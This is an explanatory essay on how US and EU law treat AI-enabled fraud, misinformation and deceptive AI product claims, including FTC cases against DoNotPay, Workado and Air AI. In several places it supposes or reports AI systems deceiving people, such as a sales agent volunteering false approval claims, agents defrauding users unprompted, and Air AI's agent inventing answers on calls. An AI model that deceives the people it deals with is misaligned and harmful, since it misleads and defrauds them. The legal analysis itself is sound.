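# General law or AI-specific rules: how each handles misinformation, fraud and product deception involving AI

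## Who can be bound, and by what kind of law

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write advertisements, hold telephone conversations and imitate a particular person's voice or face, and people use them to mislead others. A company may exaggerate what its AI product does, a swindler may clone a voice to steal someone's savings, or a prankster may circulate a fabricated speech. Sometimes the system produces a falsehood that nobody asked for. Governments can respond with general law, such as the law of fraud, consumer protection and defamation, which applies whatever tool someone used. Or they can write AI-specific rules, which impose duties and bans because somebody built, supplied or used an AI system. The United States relies heavily on general law, with a growing number of state statutes about AI. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies alongside its older consumer law.

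How well general law or AI-specific rules work depends a good deal on whom they can bind, and several parties usually stand between an AI model and the person it harms.

### From the model to the victim

In an invented case, a company trains a large model that can converse aloud. A second company rents access to the model and builds a telephone sales agent, which it sells under its own brand with the promise that the agent "never misquotes a price". An investment firm buys the agent to sell a course. It gives the agent the cloned voice of a well-known television presenter and instructs it to tell people that the course will double their savings within a year. The firm knows this is false, and the presenter has never heard of the firm. A telephone carrier carries the calls. A retired teacher answers one, believes she is talking to the presenter, and pays $3,000. Later a stranger gets a recording,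 edits it so that the presenter seems to call an approved vaccine poisonous, and posts it on a social media platform.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, covers some of these parties. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and others can build into their own products. The maker of the sales agent is also a provider, because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name. In plainer terms, both are developers. The investment firm is a deployer, because it uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, probably including the stranger with the edited clip. The carrier and the platform have no role under these definitions unless they supply or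 use AI themselves.

The teacher has no duties under the Act either. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call someone in her position the "recipient", a person who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. They use "deployer" for the business in the middle that adapts a model, which in this example is the maker of the sales agent, and they find the EU's usage unhelpful. This section uses "deployer" in the EU sense.

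A company can change roles. If the investment firm had paid a contractor to build the agent and then put it into service under the firm's own name, the firm would be the provider. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, explains that this stops companies from outsourcing their duties along with the technical work. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can also become its provider by substantially modifying it or changing its intended purpose. A supplier is still covered if it keeps the software on its own servers. The European Commission's non-binding guidance treats access through a programming interface as making the system available, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*.

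These roles matter because the parties know and control different things. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but does not know that anyone will use it to sell investment courses. The maker of the sales agent adapts the model for telephone selling, often with less technical skill than the developer. The investment firm knows what it wants to tell people but little about how the model might go wrong. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in such a chain has a complete picture, and that a regulator who puts every duty on one party makes that party answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This objection is fair when the AI does something unexpected, but much weaker when, as here, the investment firm ordered the lie.

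*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. The paper discusses AlienChat, an app whose developers were convicted by a Chinese court of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the app had elicited the model's behaviour.

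American consumer law does not rely on this list of roles. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act binds "persons, partnerships, or corporations", so it can apply to the model's developer, the maker of the sales agent and the investment firm, each for its own conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. The exceptions, set out in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, include common carriers, so the telephone company answers to the Federal Communications Commission instead for carrying the calls. Section 5 has no exception for platforms, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from liability for what their users post.

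### What each wrong requires

The promise that the sales agent "never misquotes a price" is a matter of product deception. The FTC (1983) set out the elements in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that lawyers still use:

- The seller must have made some representation, left something out or engaged in a practice, and that must be likely to mislead consumers.
- The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group that the seller had in view, such as the elderly.
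- The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

This test is not hard for the FTC to meet. The agency must show that a claim is likely to mislead, but it doesn't have to find anyone the seller actually fooled. It presumes that express claims are material, and fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously, and it does not hold a seller to every outlandish reading of an advertisement. Its example, from an older case, is the few "misguided souls" who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC would probably have let the maker of the sales agent call it "your star employee", which, unlike "never misquotes a price", is not a claim that someone can check.

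The test for deception does not depend on the technology. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an advertiser deceives television viewers if it uses an undisclosed mock-up and lets them think they are watching a real product test. The same reasoning applies if the advertiser uses an AI-generated video instead. The EU's counterpart, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bans misleading practices by traders without requiring proof of intent. The European Commission expects advertisers who personalise content with AI to obey consumer law as well as the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's summary of its guidance, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

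Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. The FTC set out the test for unfairness in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote it into the Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Substantial injury usually means financial harm, though a small harm to many people can be enough. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, so the agency would consider the teacher's $3,000 but give little weight to her humiliation. The FTC accepts that consumers could in theory avoid injury by hiring experts to test every product, but it considers this too expensive to be realistic.

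The unfairness test weighs benefits against harm, which gives the maker of a tool an argument that someone who lies to consumers does not have. For example, thousands of honest businesses may want a telephone agent that one swindler abuses. The FTC also considers the wider burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. Banks are outside the FTC's reach under Section 5, but their own regulators, including the Federal Reserve, apply the same tests for deception and unfairness.

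The investment firm committed fraud, which is worse than deception under Section 5, because it knowingly deceived someone to obtain her money. A federal prosecutor could charge it with wire fraud, which covers schemes that use the telephone or the internet, and would have to prove a material falsehood and an intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor would not have to prove anything about AI, and could use the cloned voice as evidence of the lie, much like a forged letterhead.

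The intent requirement matters a great deal when AI is involved, because many of the falsehoods arise without anyone intending to deceive. If the maker of the sales agent honestly but wrongly believed that it never misquoted a price, saying so would not be fraud, but it could still be deception. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, treats it as settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception, and that ordinary deception law applies when a company makes an express, checkable claim about an AI product without substantiation. If the sales agent, without being instructed to, told the teacher that the government had approved the course, a prosecutor would struggle to find a person who intended that lie. The FTC could at least argue that the firm had presented a misleading claim to a consumer.

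It is unsettled how far that argument goes. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the question. Under it, Spencer Fane (2026) explains, a wrong answer that comes from real technical limits would not violate Section 5 on its own, but a company that overstates its system's accuracy could still be deceiving people. Section 5 has a lighter burden of proof, but it also carries no prison term. Only the FTC can enforce it, so the teacher cannot sue under it and would have to look to state law.

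The stranger's edited clip is misinformation, meaning false or misleading content put before the public, whether or not anyone loses money. American law has no general offence of misinformation. The clip isn't fraud, because the stranger obtained nothing by it, and it falls outside Section 5 because he wasn't selling anything. The FTC's (2016) policy statement on deceptive advertising formats covers only commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate. The presenter might sue for defamation, but as a public figure she would have to show that the clip harmed her reputation and that the stranger knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Viewers who believed the clip and skipped the vaccine would struggle to find any claim against him.

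The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits how far a legislature can fill this gap. Fraud is one of the few traditional categories of speech that the government can regulate based on their content without automatically facing strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test. Sayyed cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026) as support. Falsehood alone is not one of those categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military honours.

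### Who is bound, and does the rule mention AI?

Whether a rule binds the user of an AI system or its maker is a separate question from whether the rule mentions AI, though arguments about AI law often merge the two. Some general laws bind users and some bind makers, and the same is true of AI-specific rules.

| | General law | AI-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Binds the user** | Fraud law, against a caller who takes money with a cloned voice | State election deepfake laws, against people who spread fabricated recordings of candidates |
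| **Binds the maker** | Section 5, against a company that overstates what its AI product can do | The EU AI Act's duty on providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation |

Some laws fit more than one category, such as the AI Act's labelling duties, which apply to both providers and deployers. General law binds makers less than one might expect. Section 5 readily covers a maker's own false claims, but it makes the maker liable for its customers' lies only in limited circumstances. The FTC took conflicting positions on those circumstances in the case of Rytr, an AI writing tool.

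People use the phrase "use-based regulation" for two different policies. One is to leave the tool alone and use general law to punish whoever does harm with it. The FTC took this approach in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which withdrew its earlier order against Rytr in December 2025. The agency said that people who use AI to break the law "should be held accountable", but that the mere possibility of misuse does not make a tool illegal.

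It can also mean AI-specific duties that deployers must meet in advance, whether or not anyone is harmed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the phrase in this sense in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. They argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

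Fraud law requires no AI paperwork from an honest business, while a bill like HB 1709 makes it write assessments however well it behaves. The investment firm in the invented case was lying on purpose and would presumably have lied in its assessment too. Advance duties make more sense against unintended harms, because a company that has to look for a fault may find it before a customer does. Someone who says that governments should regulate uses and not models may therefore want new obligations for a very large number of businesses, or no new law at all.

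Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that use-based regulation is often more onerous than regulation of models. They object to the duties it imposes in advance but accept fraud law, and they note that identity fraud is already illegal. They are also dissatisfied with rules that single out particular models, such as California's SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but was vetoed by the governor in 2024. They would rather regulate the largest developers as companies, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, to address the new kinds of risk that the most advanced systems may bring.

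## The argument for punishing harmful use, and the replies to it

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, has argued at length for leaving AI tools alone and punishing the people who misuse them. It invests in AI companies, many of them startups, so it stands to gain if lawmakers agree, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* responds to this concern by saying that a16z's funds run for 10 to 20 years, and that the firm would lose money if unsafe products turned the public against AI.

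Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, put the firm's case most simply. With one premise added from elsewhere, it goes like this:

1. People cause the harm. If someone commits fraud with an AI model, the person who planned the fraud is to blame.
2. The harm is already illegal. The laws against fraud, deceptive trade practices and discrimination have no exception for AI.
3. The same tool has good uses, and a rule that makes it useless to swindlers may make it worse for everyone else.
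4. AI is hard to define in law, so a statute about it will probably cover too much or too little.
5. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers onto a new rule, and a startup can't.

Therefore governments should enforce existing law against people who do harm with AI, and should not regulate how companies develop it.

The premise about definitions comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who rejects the argument's conclusion. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the practical difficulties any regulator of AI would face. The premise counts against AI-specific duties on users as much as against duties on developers.

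The firm calls regulating development a "bank shot". Someone who wants less fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or can require every company whose tool might help a fraudster to assess that risk in writing. In the invented case of the investment course, the model's developer could have written a long assessment without learning that the course was worthless.

All five premises are at least partly true, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Even if one person caused a harm, someone else might have been able to prevent it with little effort. And a law against fraud does little for the victim if the fraudster is never caught.

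a16z's proposals are also less absolute than its slogans, and include AI-specific rules, some of which bind developers. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm suggests that Congress require developers of more powerful models to publish some basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the period its training data covers. It would also have AI companies offer parental controls and tell minors that they are talking to a machine.

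### Is the harm already illegal?

People who agree on little else agree that general law covers fraud and product deception involving AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC under President Trump, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but should not oversee the technology as a whole (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In September he warned AI companies that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are accountable for it (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

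By contrast, laws against misinformation cover only a few narrow areas because of the First Amendment, according to *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025), a survey of American law in housing, employment, lending, insurance and what it calls the information environment. About a dozen states, for example, forbid lies about when, where or how to vote, and Babwah Brennen et al. saw no reason why those laws would not cover an AI-generated notice with the wrong date. None of these laws would cover the fabricated clip about the vaccine, which leaves only the presenter's possible claim for defamation.

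A defender of general law can reply that this is not a gap. If people may lawfully tell a lie in a pamphlet, perhaps they should be free to tell it in an AI-generated video. That is a respectable argument for tolerating the harm, but it doesn't show that existing law already deals with it.

The survey also found that state consumer protection statutes apply to lenders who use AI, but usually only after someone has suffered a harm that the statute recognises. They do not require lenders to audit their algorithms beforehand. As of September 2025, no state required insurers to tell customers when they used AI to help set a price or review a claim.

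Some gaps arise because older laws assume that people make the decisions. Antitrust law often requires proof that competitors made an agreement, which is hard to find when landlords all follow the same pricing software. Most state insurance laws prohibit only intentional discrimination, and an insurer may not know why its model charged someone more. Fraud law's intent requirement causes the same difficulty. Babwah Brennen and colleagues did not measure how often these gaps leave victims without a remedy, and they describe their survey as a first attempt that others should complete.

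The Australian Treasury examined a narrower question, whether the Australian Consumer Law adequately protects buyers of AI products. That law bans misleading conduct in trade, even when it is unintentional, and guarantees the quality of what people buy. The Treasury's final report, published in 2025, concluded that the law was broadly able to protect these buyers, though some points needed clarifying, such as how its distinction between goods and services applies to software. This is good evidence for a16z's view of ordinary sales, where the buyer knows who the seller is. It is weak evidence about anonymous scams or political fabrications, which consumer guarantees are not designed to address.

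a16z accepts that even a law without gaps needs someone to enforce it. Perault wants technical training for prosecutors. In its federal roadmap, a16z asks Congress to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and expertise, and to have the Justice Department and other agencies look for gaps in the law. The firm also predicts that weak enforcement will tempt governments to regulate developers instead, because checking paperwork is easier than prosecuting a crime. Its preferred policy therefore depends on public spending that may not happen.

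### Hammers and internet protocols

Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but lawmakers do not write separate rules for how companies make hammers. The comparison is hard to fault as an account of who deserves blame, since the investment firm could have run the same swindle without AI by hiring actors to read a script.

The hammer comparison is less helpful on the toolmaker's duties. Someone who buys a hammer and is hurt when the head flies off can sue the manufacturer under product liability law. a16z approves of such law, at least where the injured person can show a safer, economically feasible design existed. So the comparison does not settle whether a model that readily impersonates a television presenter has a defective design.

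A hammer's maker also can't see how the hammer is used after it is sold, while a company that runs a model on its own servers processes every request. If a hammer's maker knew the target of each blow in advance and could stop it, most people would expect the maker to act. The analogy fits better when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Ball points out that such a developer often cannot monitor how people use the model, and that malicious users can remove its safeguards, frequently at little cost.

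This argument depends largely on comparing AI to a hammer. Governments do regulate how companies make cars and medicines, and anyone who starts from those examples will reach the opposite conclusion. It would be more useful to ask how much damage one user can do with the tool and how much it would cost its maker to prevent it.

Perault also draws a comparison with the protocols underneath the internet: TCP/IP (which governs how computers exchange data), HTTP (which serves web pages) and SMTP (which carries email). He argues that the United States did not regulate these protocols and instead applied the law to the websites, companies and people that used them. This is better evidence than his hammer comparison because it is a real policy that is well known to have produced a great deal of innovation.

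But a protocol only moves a message, while an AI model can write the message and speak it in a stolen voice. Protocols also have a poor record on fraud. SMTP originally had no reliable way to verify a sender, which helped spammers. Telephone callers could similarly fake the number on the recipient's display. After years of cases against robocallers, Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, which required telephone companies to adopt technology for authenticating callers' numbers. The Act did not end robocalls, but Congress had evidently decided that punishing callers was not enough.

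### Existing law can also bind developers

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the Biden administration, agrees with a16z that existing law applies to AI but draws a very different conclusion. In a post on X on September 13, 2026, she wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", and that "there's no AI exemption" from existing law (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). Perault had written almost the same thing about exemptions in January 2025, but he had in mind criminals who use AI rather than the companies that build it.

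Khan made the case again in an op-ed and discussed it with Juana Summers on public radio on October 1 (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). One law she relies on is the ban on unfair methods of competition, which is also in Section 5 of the FTC Act. In *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934), a company sold penny sweets to children and hid a coin in a few of the wrappers, which turned each purchase into a small gamble. Competitors who disapproved of the practice lost business. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the company even though the practice was not necessarily a crime. Khan suggests that an AI developer could break the same rule by doing something dangerous, knowing that its rivals may feel compelled to follow.

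The theory seems untested against AI developers, and it fits a race between companies better than fraud by a customer. It might apply to a voice-cloning company that stopped checking whether speakers had consented, knowing that competitors would have to do the same. It would not help the FTC much if a customer got around a careful company's checks.

Khan doesn't think existing law is enough, either. "Congress needs to legislate," she said in a television interview on October 4, pointing to the history of rules for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) also reported her advice to take the FTC's new investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because its chairman takes direction from the president. A broad, general statute adapts easily to new technology, but how regulators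 apply it can change with each new administration, as it did when the FTC reversed itself over Rytr.

a16z's own proposals are in tension with the claim that existing law is adequate, because they too would be AI-specific rules, written in favour of developers. The firm wants courts to presume that the user, not the developer, is liable for whatever the user prompts a model to produce. A victim could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the developer had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm also asks lawmakers to consider caps on damages in AI cases and a deadline for claims after a product's release.

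The firm's reason is that pending lawsuits could impose huge damages on companies whose general-purpose tools other people misused. It fears a "liability cartel", a market in which only the richest companies can afford to be sued. It may be right, but then it is arguing that general law would treat developers too harshly and that Congress or the states should change that law.

### Ten thousand frauds in a day

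Ball agrees with a16z that prosecution after the fact should remain the main way to police crimes committed with AI, but he doubts that it can be the only way. He imagines a near future in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulates only how AI is used, the police must respond to every case, while the model's developer may face no consequences and has little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Ball considers it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to government and therefore to taxpayers. He also expects the problem to spread, because a capability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much within about a year.

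The figure is hypothetical, but if each fraud took one investigator a week, a single day's frauds would keep 200 investigators busy for about a year.

Prosecutors don't have to bring a separate case for each victim, though. If a single gang committed all 10,000 frauds, one wire fraud case could cover them all, and the number of victims would mainly lengthen the sentence. The example is more troubling if a thousand separate swindlers each cheated ten people, or if the gang lives in a country that won't extradite its members. Cheap AI makes it more likely that there will be many separate swindlers, because someone who could never have hired a call centre can now run one alone.

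Lawyers and economists often want liability to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. a16z concedes that this principle seems to favor holding developers liable, because they, not users, control the design of their systems. But it argues that safeguards strong enough to bring misuse close to zero would ruin the product. For instance, a company might refuse whole categories of questions or give everyone blander answers.

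That is a good answer to someone who demands zero misuse, but a poor one to someone who asks for measures that take little effort, such as suspending an account that makes thousands of near-identical calls in a celebrity's voice. Ball says that frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, must take primary responsibility for monitoring for illicit requests, among other tasks. The weakness of this approach is that a swindler who loses his account can switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors.

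Ball does not want a government regulator to impose these measures, because he thinks interest groups would capture it and it would lag behind the technology. He would have the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury) when customers misuse their models, but the FTC could still enforce consumer protection law against them. The retired teacher would lose any tort claim she might have had against the model's developer, and would have to rely on certification to prevent frauds like hers.

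### Rules for users, for models or for companies

Duties on those who deploy AI do not restrict AI research, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such duties are often more onerous than duties on model developers, partly because they fall on more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that develop the most advanced models, far fewer than the businesses that HB 1709 would have covered.

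As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 businesses each spent $10,000 on assessments, the total would be $1 billion, compared with $100 million if ten developers each spent $10 million on compliance.

The larger harm from such a bill may be unseen, because it would discourage deployers from using AI. They would have to answer technical questions about their AI systems that expert researchers might struggle with, so some would decide not to use AI and others would let only senior managers approve it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people throughout the economy experiment with it.

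This objection is strong against HB 1709 but weak against lighter duties on deployers. A rule requiring businesses to tell callers when they are talking to a machine would cost very little. It also leaves a16z's position largely intact, since the firm dislikes impact assessments too.

Rules that apply to particular models have a different problem, which is that they become outdated. California's SB 1047 based its threshold on the computing power used in training, as a rough proxy for a model's capability. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power when it was run. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are well behind the frontier.

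Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it is unclear what should count toward a training-compute threshold. A company may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and a statute would have to specify whether that computing counts. A developer could then arrange its work to stay just under the threshold. Training compute is an even worse proxy for the risk of fraud, because a swindler can clone a voice convincingly with a fairly small model.

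Supporters of the alternative, entity-based regulation, compare banks with drug manufacturers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so governments regulate the bank. On this view, AI developers are more like banks, because they update their systems constantly and because some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, are not properties of any model.

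Legislators can track a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods. A spending trigger of $1 billion a year also exempts startups, which addresses the premise about small firms.

That exemption leaves a serious gap for fraud. Neither the maker of the telephone sales agent nor a typical small seller of voice-cloning software would ever come near $1 billion. The developer safety statutes that some states have since passed also focus on the most advanced systems. Entity-based regulation would be more relevant to deception if an AI system began to defraud its own users without being instructed to. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that regulating use makes little sense when the users are the victims.

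### When to wait for harm and when to act first

The economist Steven Shavell offered a more orderly way to think about this dispute in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a company spends money to prevent harm because it expects to pay for any harm it causes. Regulation requires precautions in advance, whether or not any harm would have followed. Shavell asked which does more to produce sensible precautions and found that the answer depends on four factors.

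| | Liability after harm does better if | Regulation before harm does better if |
|---|---|---|
| **Who knows the risk?** | The party creating the risk understands it better than a regulator could | The regulator knows more, perhaps because it can pay for research that no single company would fund |
| **Can the injurer pay?** | Its assets would cover the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
| **Is a suit likely?** | Victims can tell who harmed them and have enough at stake to sue | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
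| **What does administration cost?** | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Officials can check compliance cheaply, and lawsuits would be frequent and expensive |

Shavell thought that administrative costs and differences in knowledge usually favour liability, while regulation has the advantage when those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it or may escape being sued. He therefore expected a sensible society to use both.

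The two problems with liability, that a company may be unable to pay damages and may never be successfully sued, multiply each other. Suppose a company's product might cause $1 million of harm, and some precaution would reduce the chance of this by ten percentage points. The precaution is worth $100,000 to society. But the company has only $50,000, and believes a victim would sue it successfully one time in ten. To the company, the precaution is worth a tenth of a tenth of $50,000, or $500. If a legislature raised the damages to $10 million, this would not change, because the company would still have only $50,000 to lose.

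a16z also asks that each defendant in an AI case pay only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a court found the investment firm 80% responsible for the teacher's loss of $3,000 and the maker of the sales agent 20% responsible. Under a16z's proposal, she would get only $600 if the investment firm had vanished. Under joint and several liability, which some American states still apply, she could collect the full $3,000 from the maker. A startup has good reason to fear that rule and the teacher has equally good reason to want it, because no liability rule can make the missing swindler pay.

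Shavell was writing about accidents, whereas fraud is deliberate. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, so a swindler's inability to pay matters less in criminal law. But the threat of prison does little to stop a swindler whom the police cannot identify. Regulating him in advance doesn't help either, since someone who ignores the law of fraud will also ignore a duty to label his calls. To work in such a case, regulation has to bind someone else the government can find, such as the developer, the telephone company or the bank.

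Companies that lie about their own AI products seem much easier to hold liable. They know, or could find out, whether their claims are true. They are also easy to identify and locate, and they have dissatisfied customers who can complain. But they may not be able to pay, as the FTC's unpaid judgment against Air AI shows.

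## Sellers who lie about their AI: DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, five cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people or helping others do so. The targets were DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. The agency announces several cases together so that other companies notice, but a sweep like this creates no new law.

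The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) considered four of the five cases routine because they concerned deceptive marketing, especially of get-rich-quick schemes, which the FTC has long pursued. The exception was the case against Rytr, which the agency brought because of what customers could do with the company's product.

DoNotPay was part of the sweep, and the FTC brought its cases against Workado and Air AI in 2025. All three companies settled, so no court has ruled on the facts. The account below is the FTC's. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. Workado took the same position in the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

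### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and said customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website attributed a flattering quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for a site where the newspaper lets young people post their work.

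In one example from the FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay, a customer who wanted to sue for assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. If the customer added questions or concerns, the chatbot replied with a note about how to update personal details. It then produced half a page containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of its legal documents and advice, and the company had not hired any lawyers to do it.

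The FTC brought two counts of deception against DoNotPay. One covered false claims, such as that the service could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations if the owner typed in an email address. The other relied on the duty of substantiation and covered the claim that the service operated like a human lawyer.

Under that duty, a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. If it has none, the advertisement is deceptive even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence the company needs depends on factors such as what it promised, how much harm a false claim would do, what the evidence would cost and what experts in the field would expect. The FTC set this out in a 1984 policy statement that predates commercial AI chatbots by decades.

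This makes the agency's job much easier when the product is an AI system. The FTC only had to ask what evidence DoNotPay had when it published the advertisement, and the company had almost none. The agency did not have to measure how often the "robot lawyer" got the law wrong, which would have required substantial research. It also avoided the problem of defining AI, which troubles the drafters of AI statutes, because the charge would have been the same if the service had relied on templates or human clerks.

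DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, roughly the price of 5,400 two-month subscriptions. It also had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025.

One of the five was Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner under a Democratic chair. When the agency first accepted the settlement in September 2024, he wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the settlement held AI companies to the standards of honest conduct "that apply to every industry". He already believed that the FTC should not regulate AI as such, because Congress had not given it that power. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a computer system that gave accurate legal advice, or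 against a less capable one that a company advertised honestly.

### A detector trained on the wrong text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or a machine had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other everyday writing. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. For most of a year, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

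Workado used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and did no training of its own, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published their test results online. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the best accuracy they got was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated text. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

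The advertised number was a real result for a different task. This is probably a common way for AI claims to go wrong, and the duty of substantiation handles it well because it requires evidence that fits the claim.

The FTC was itself a little careless with the numbers. When it announced the case, it gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the share of AI-generated text that the model caught, and accuracy also depends on how often it recognises human writing. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, compared with the half expected from a coin toss. The error does not weaken the case, because the tool's accuracy was still far below 98.3%.

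The order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. It must email its customers about the settlement, too. The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment, so customers get no refund under it. Someone who subscribed throughout would have paid more than $500.

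Each violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088, but the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5. A seller who expects to stop when caught therefore risks little from a case like this beyond bad publicity.

### Air AI and the missing $18 million

Air AI sold business coaching and a telephone agent much like the one in the invented case of the investment course. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) that the company and its owners had taken roughly $19 million from customers since February 2023. A package of coaching and software cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to resell the telephone agent to other businesses cost up to $100,000.

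Air AI said that its agent could hold conversations of up to 40 minutes with "infinite memory" and do a full-time employee's entire job. It told licence buyers that a single large client could bring them $1 million a month. It also promised refunds, and one contract guaranteed that the customer would earn at least double the price within six months or get their money back.

The agent often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. One man spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company, but his agent read out parts of the script that were not meant to be read aloud, hung up on people and made up answers, so he never showed it to the client. Some customers who bought the coaching package never received the agent. The company rarely paid the refunds.

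The FTC brought four counts:

- Two counts of deception under Section 5 concerned the earnings claims and the refund promises.
- The third, under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, concerned misrepresentations about the product's performance, as well as earnings and refunds.
- The fourth, under the Business Opportunity Rule, concerned further false promises and the company's failure to give buyers of licences the documents that the rule requires.

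Only the third count had much to do with how well the AI worked. The FTC could have brought the other counts against a company selling a product without AI, such as vending machines.

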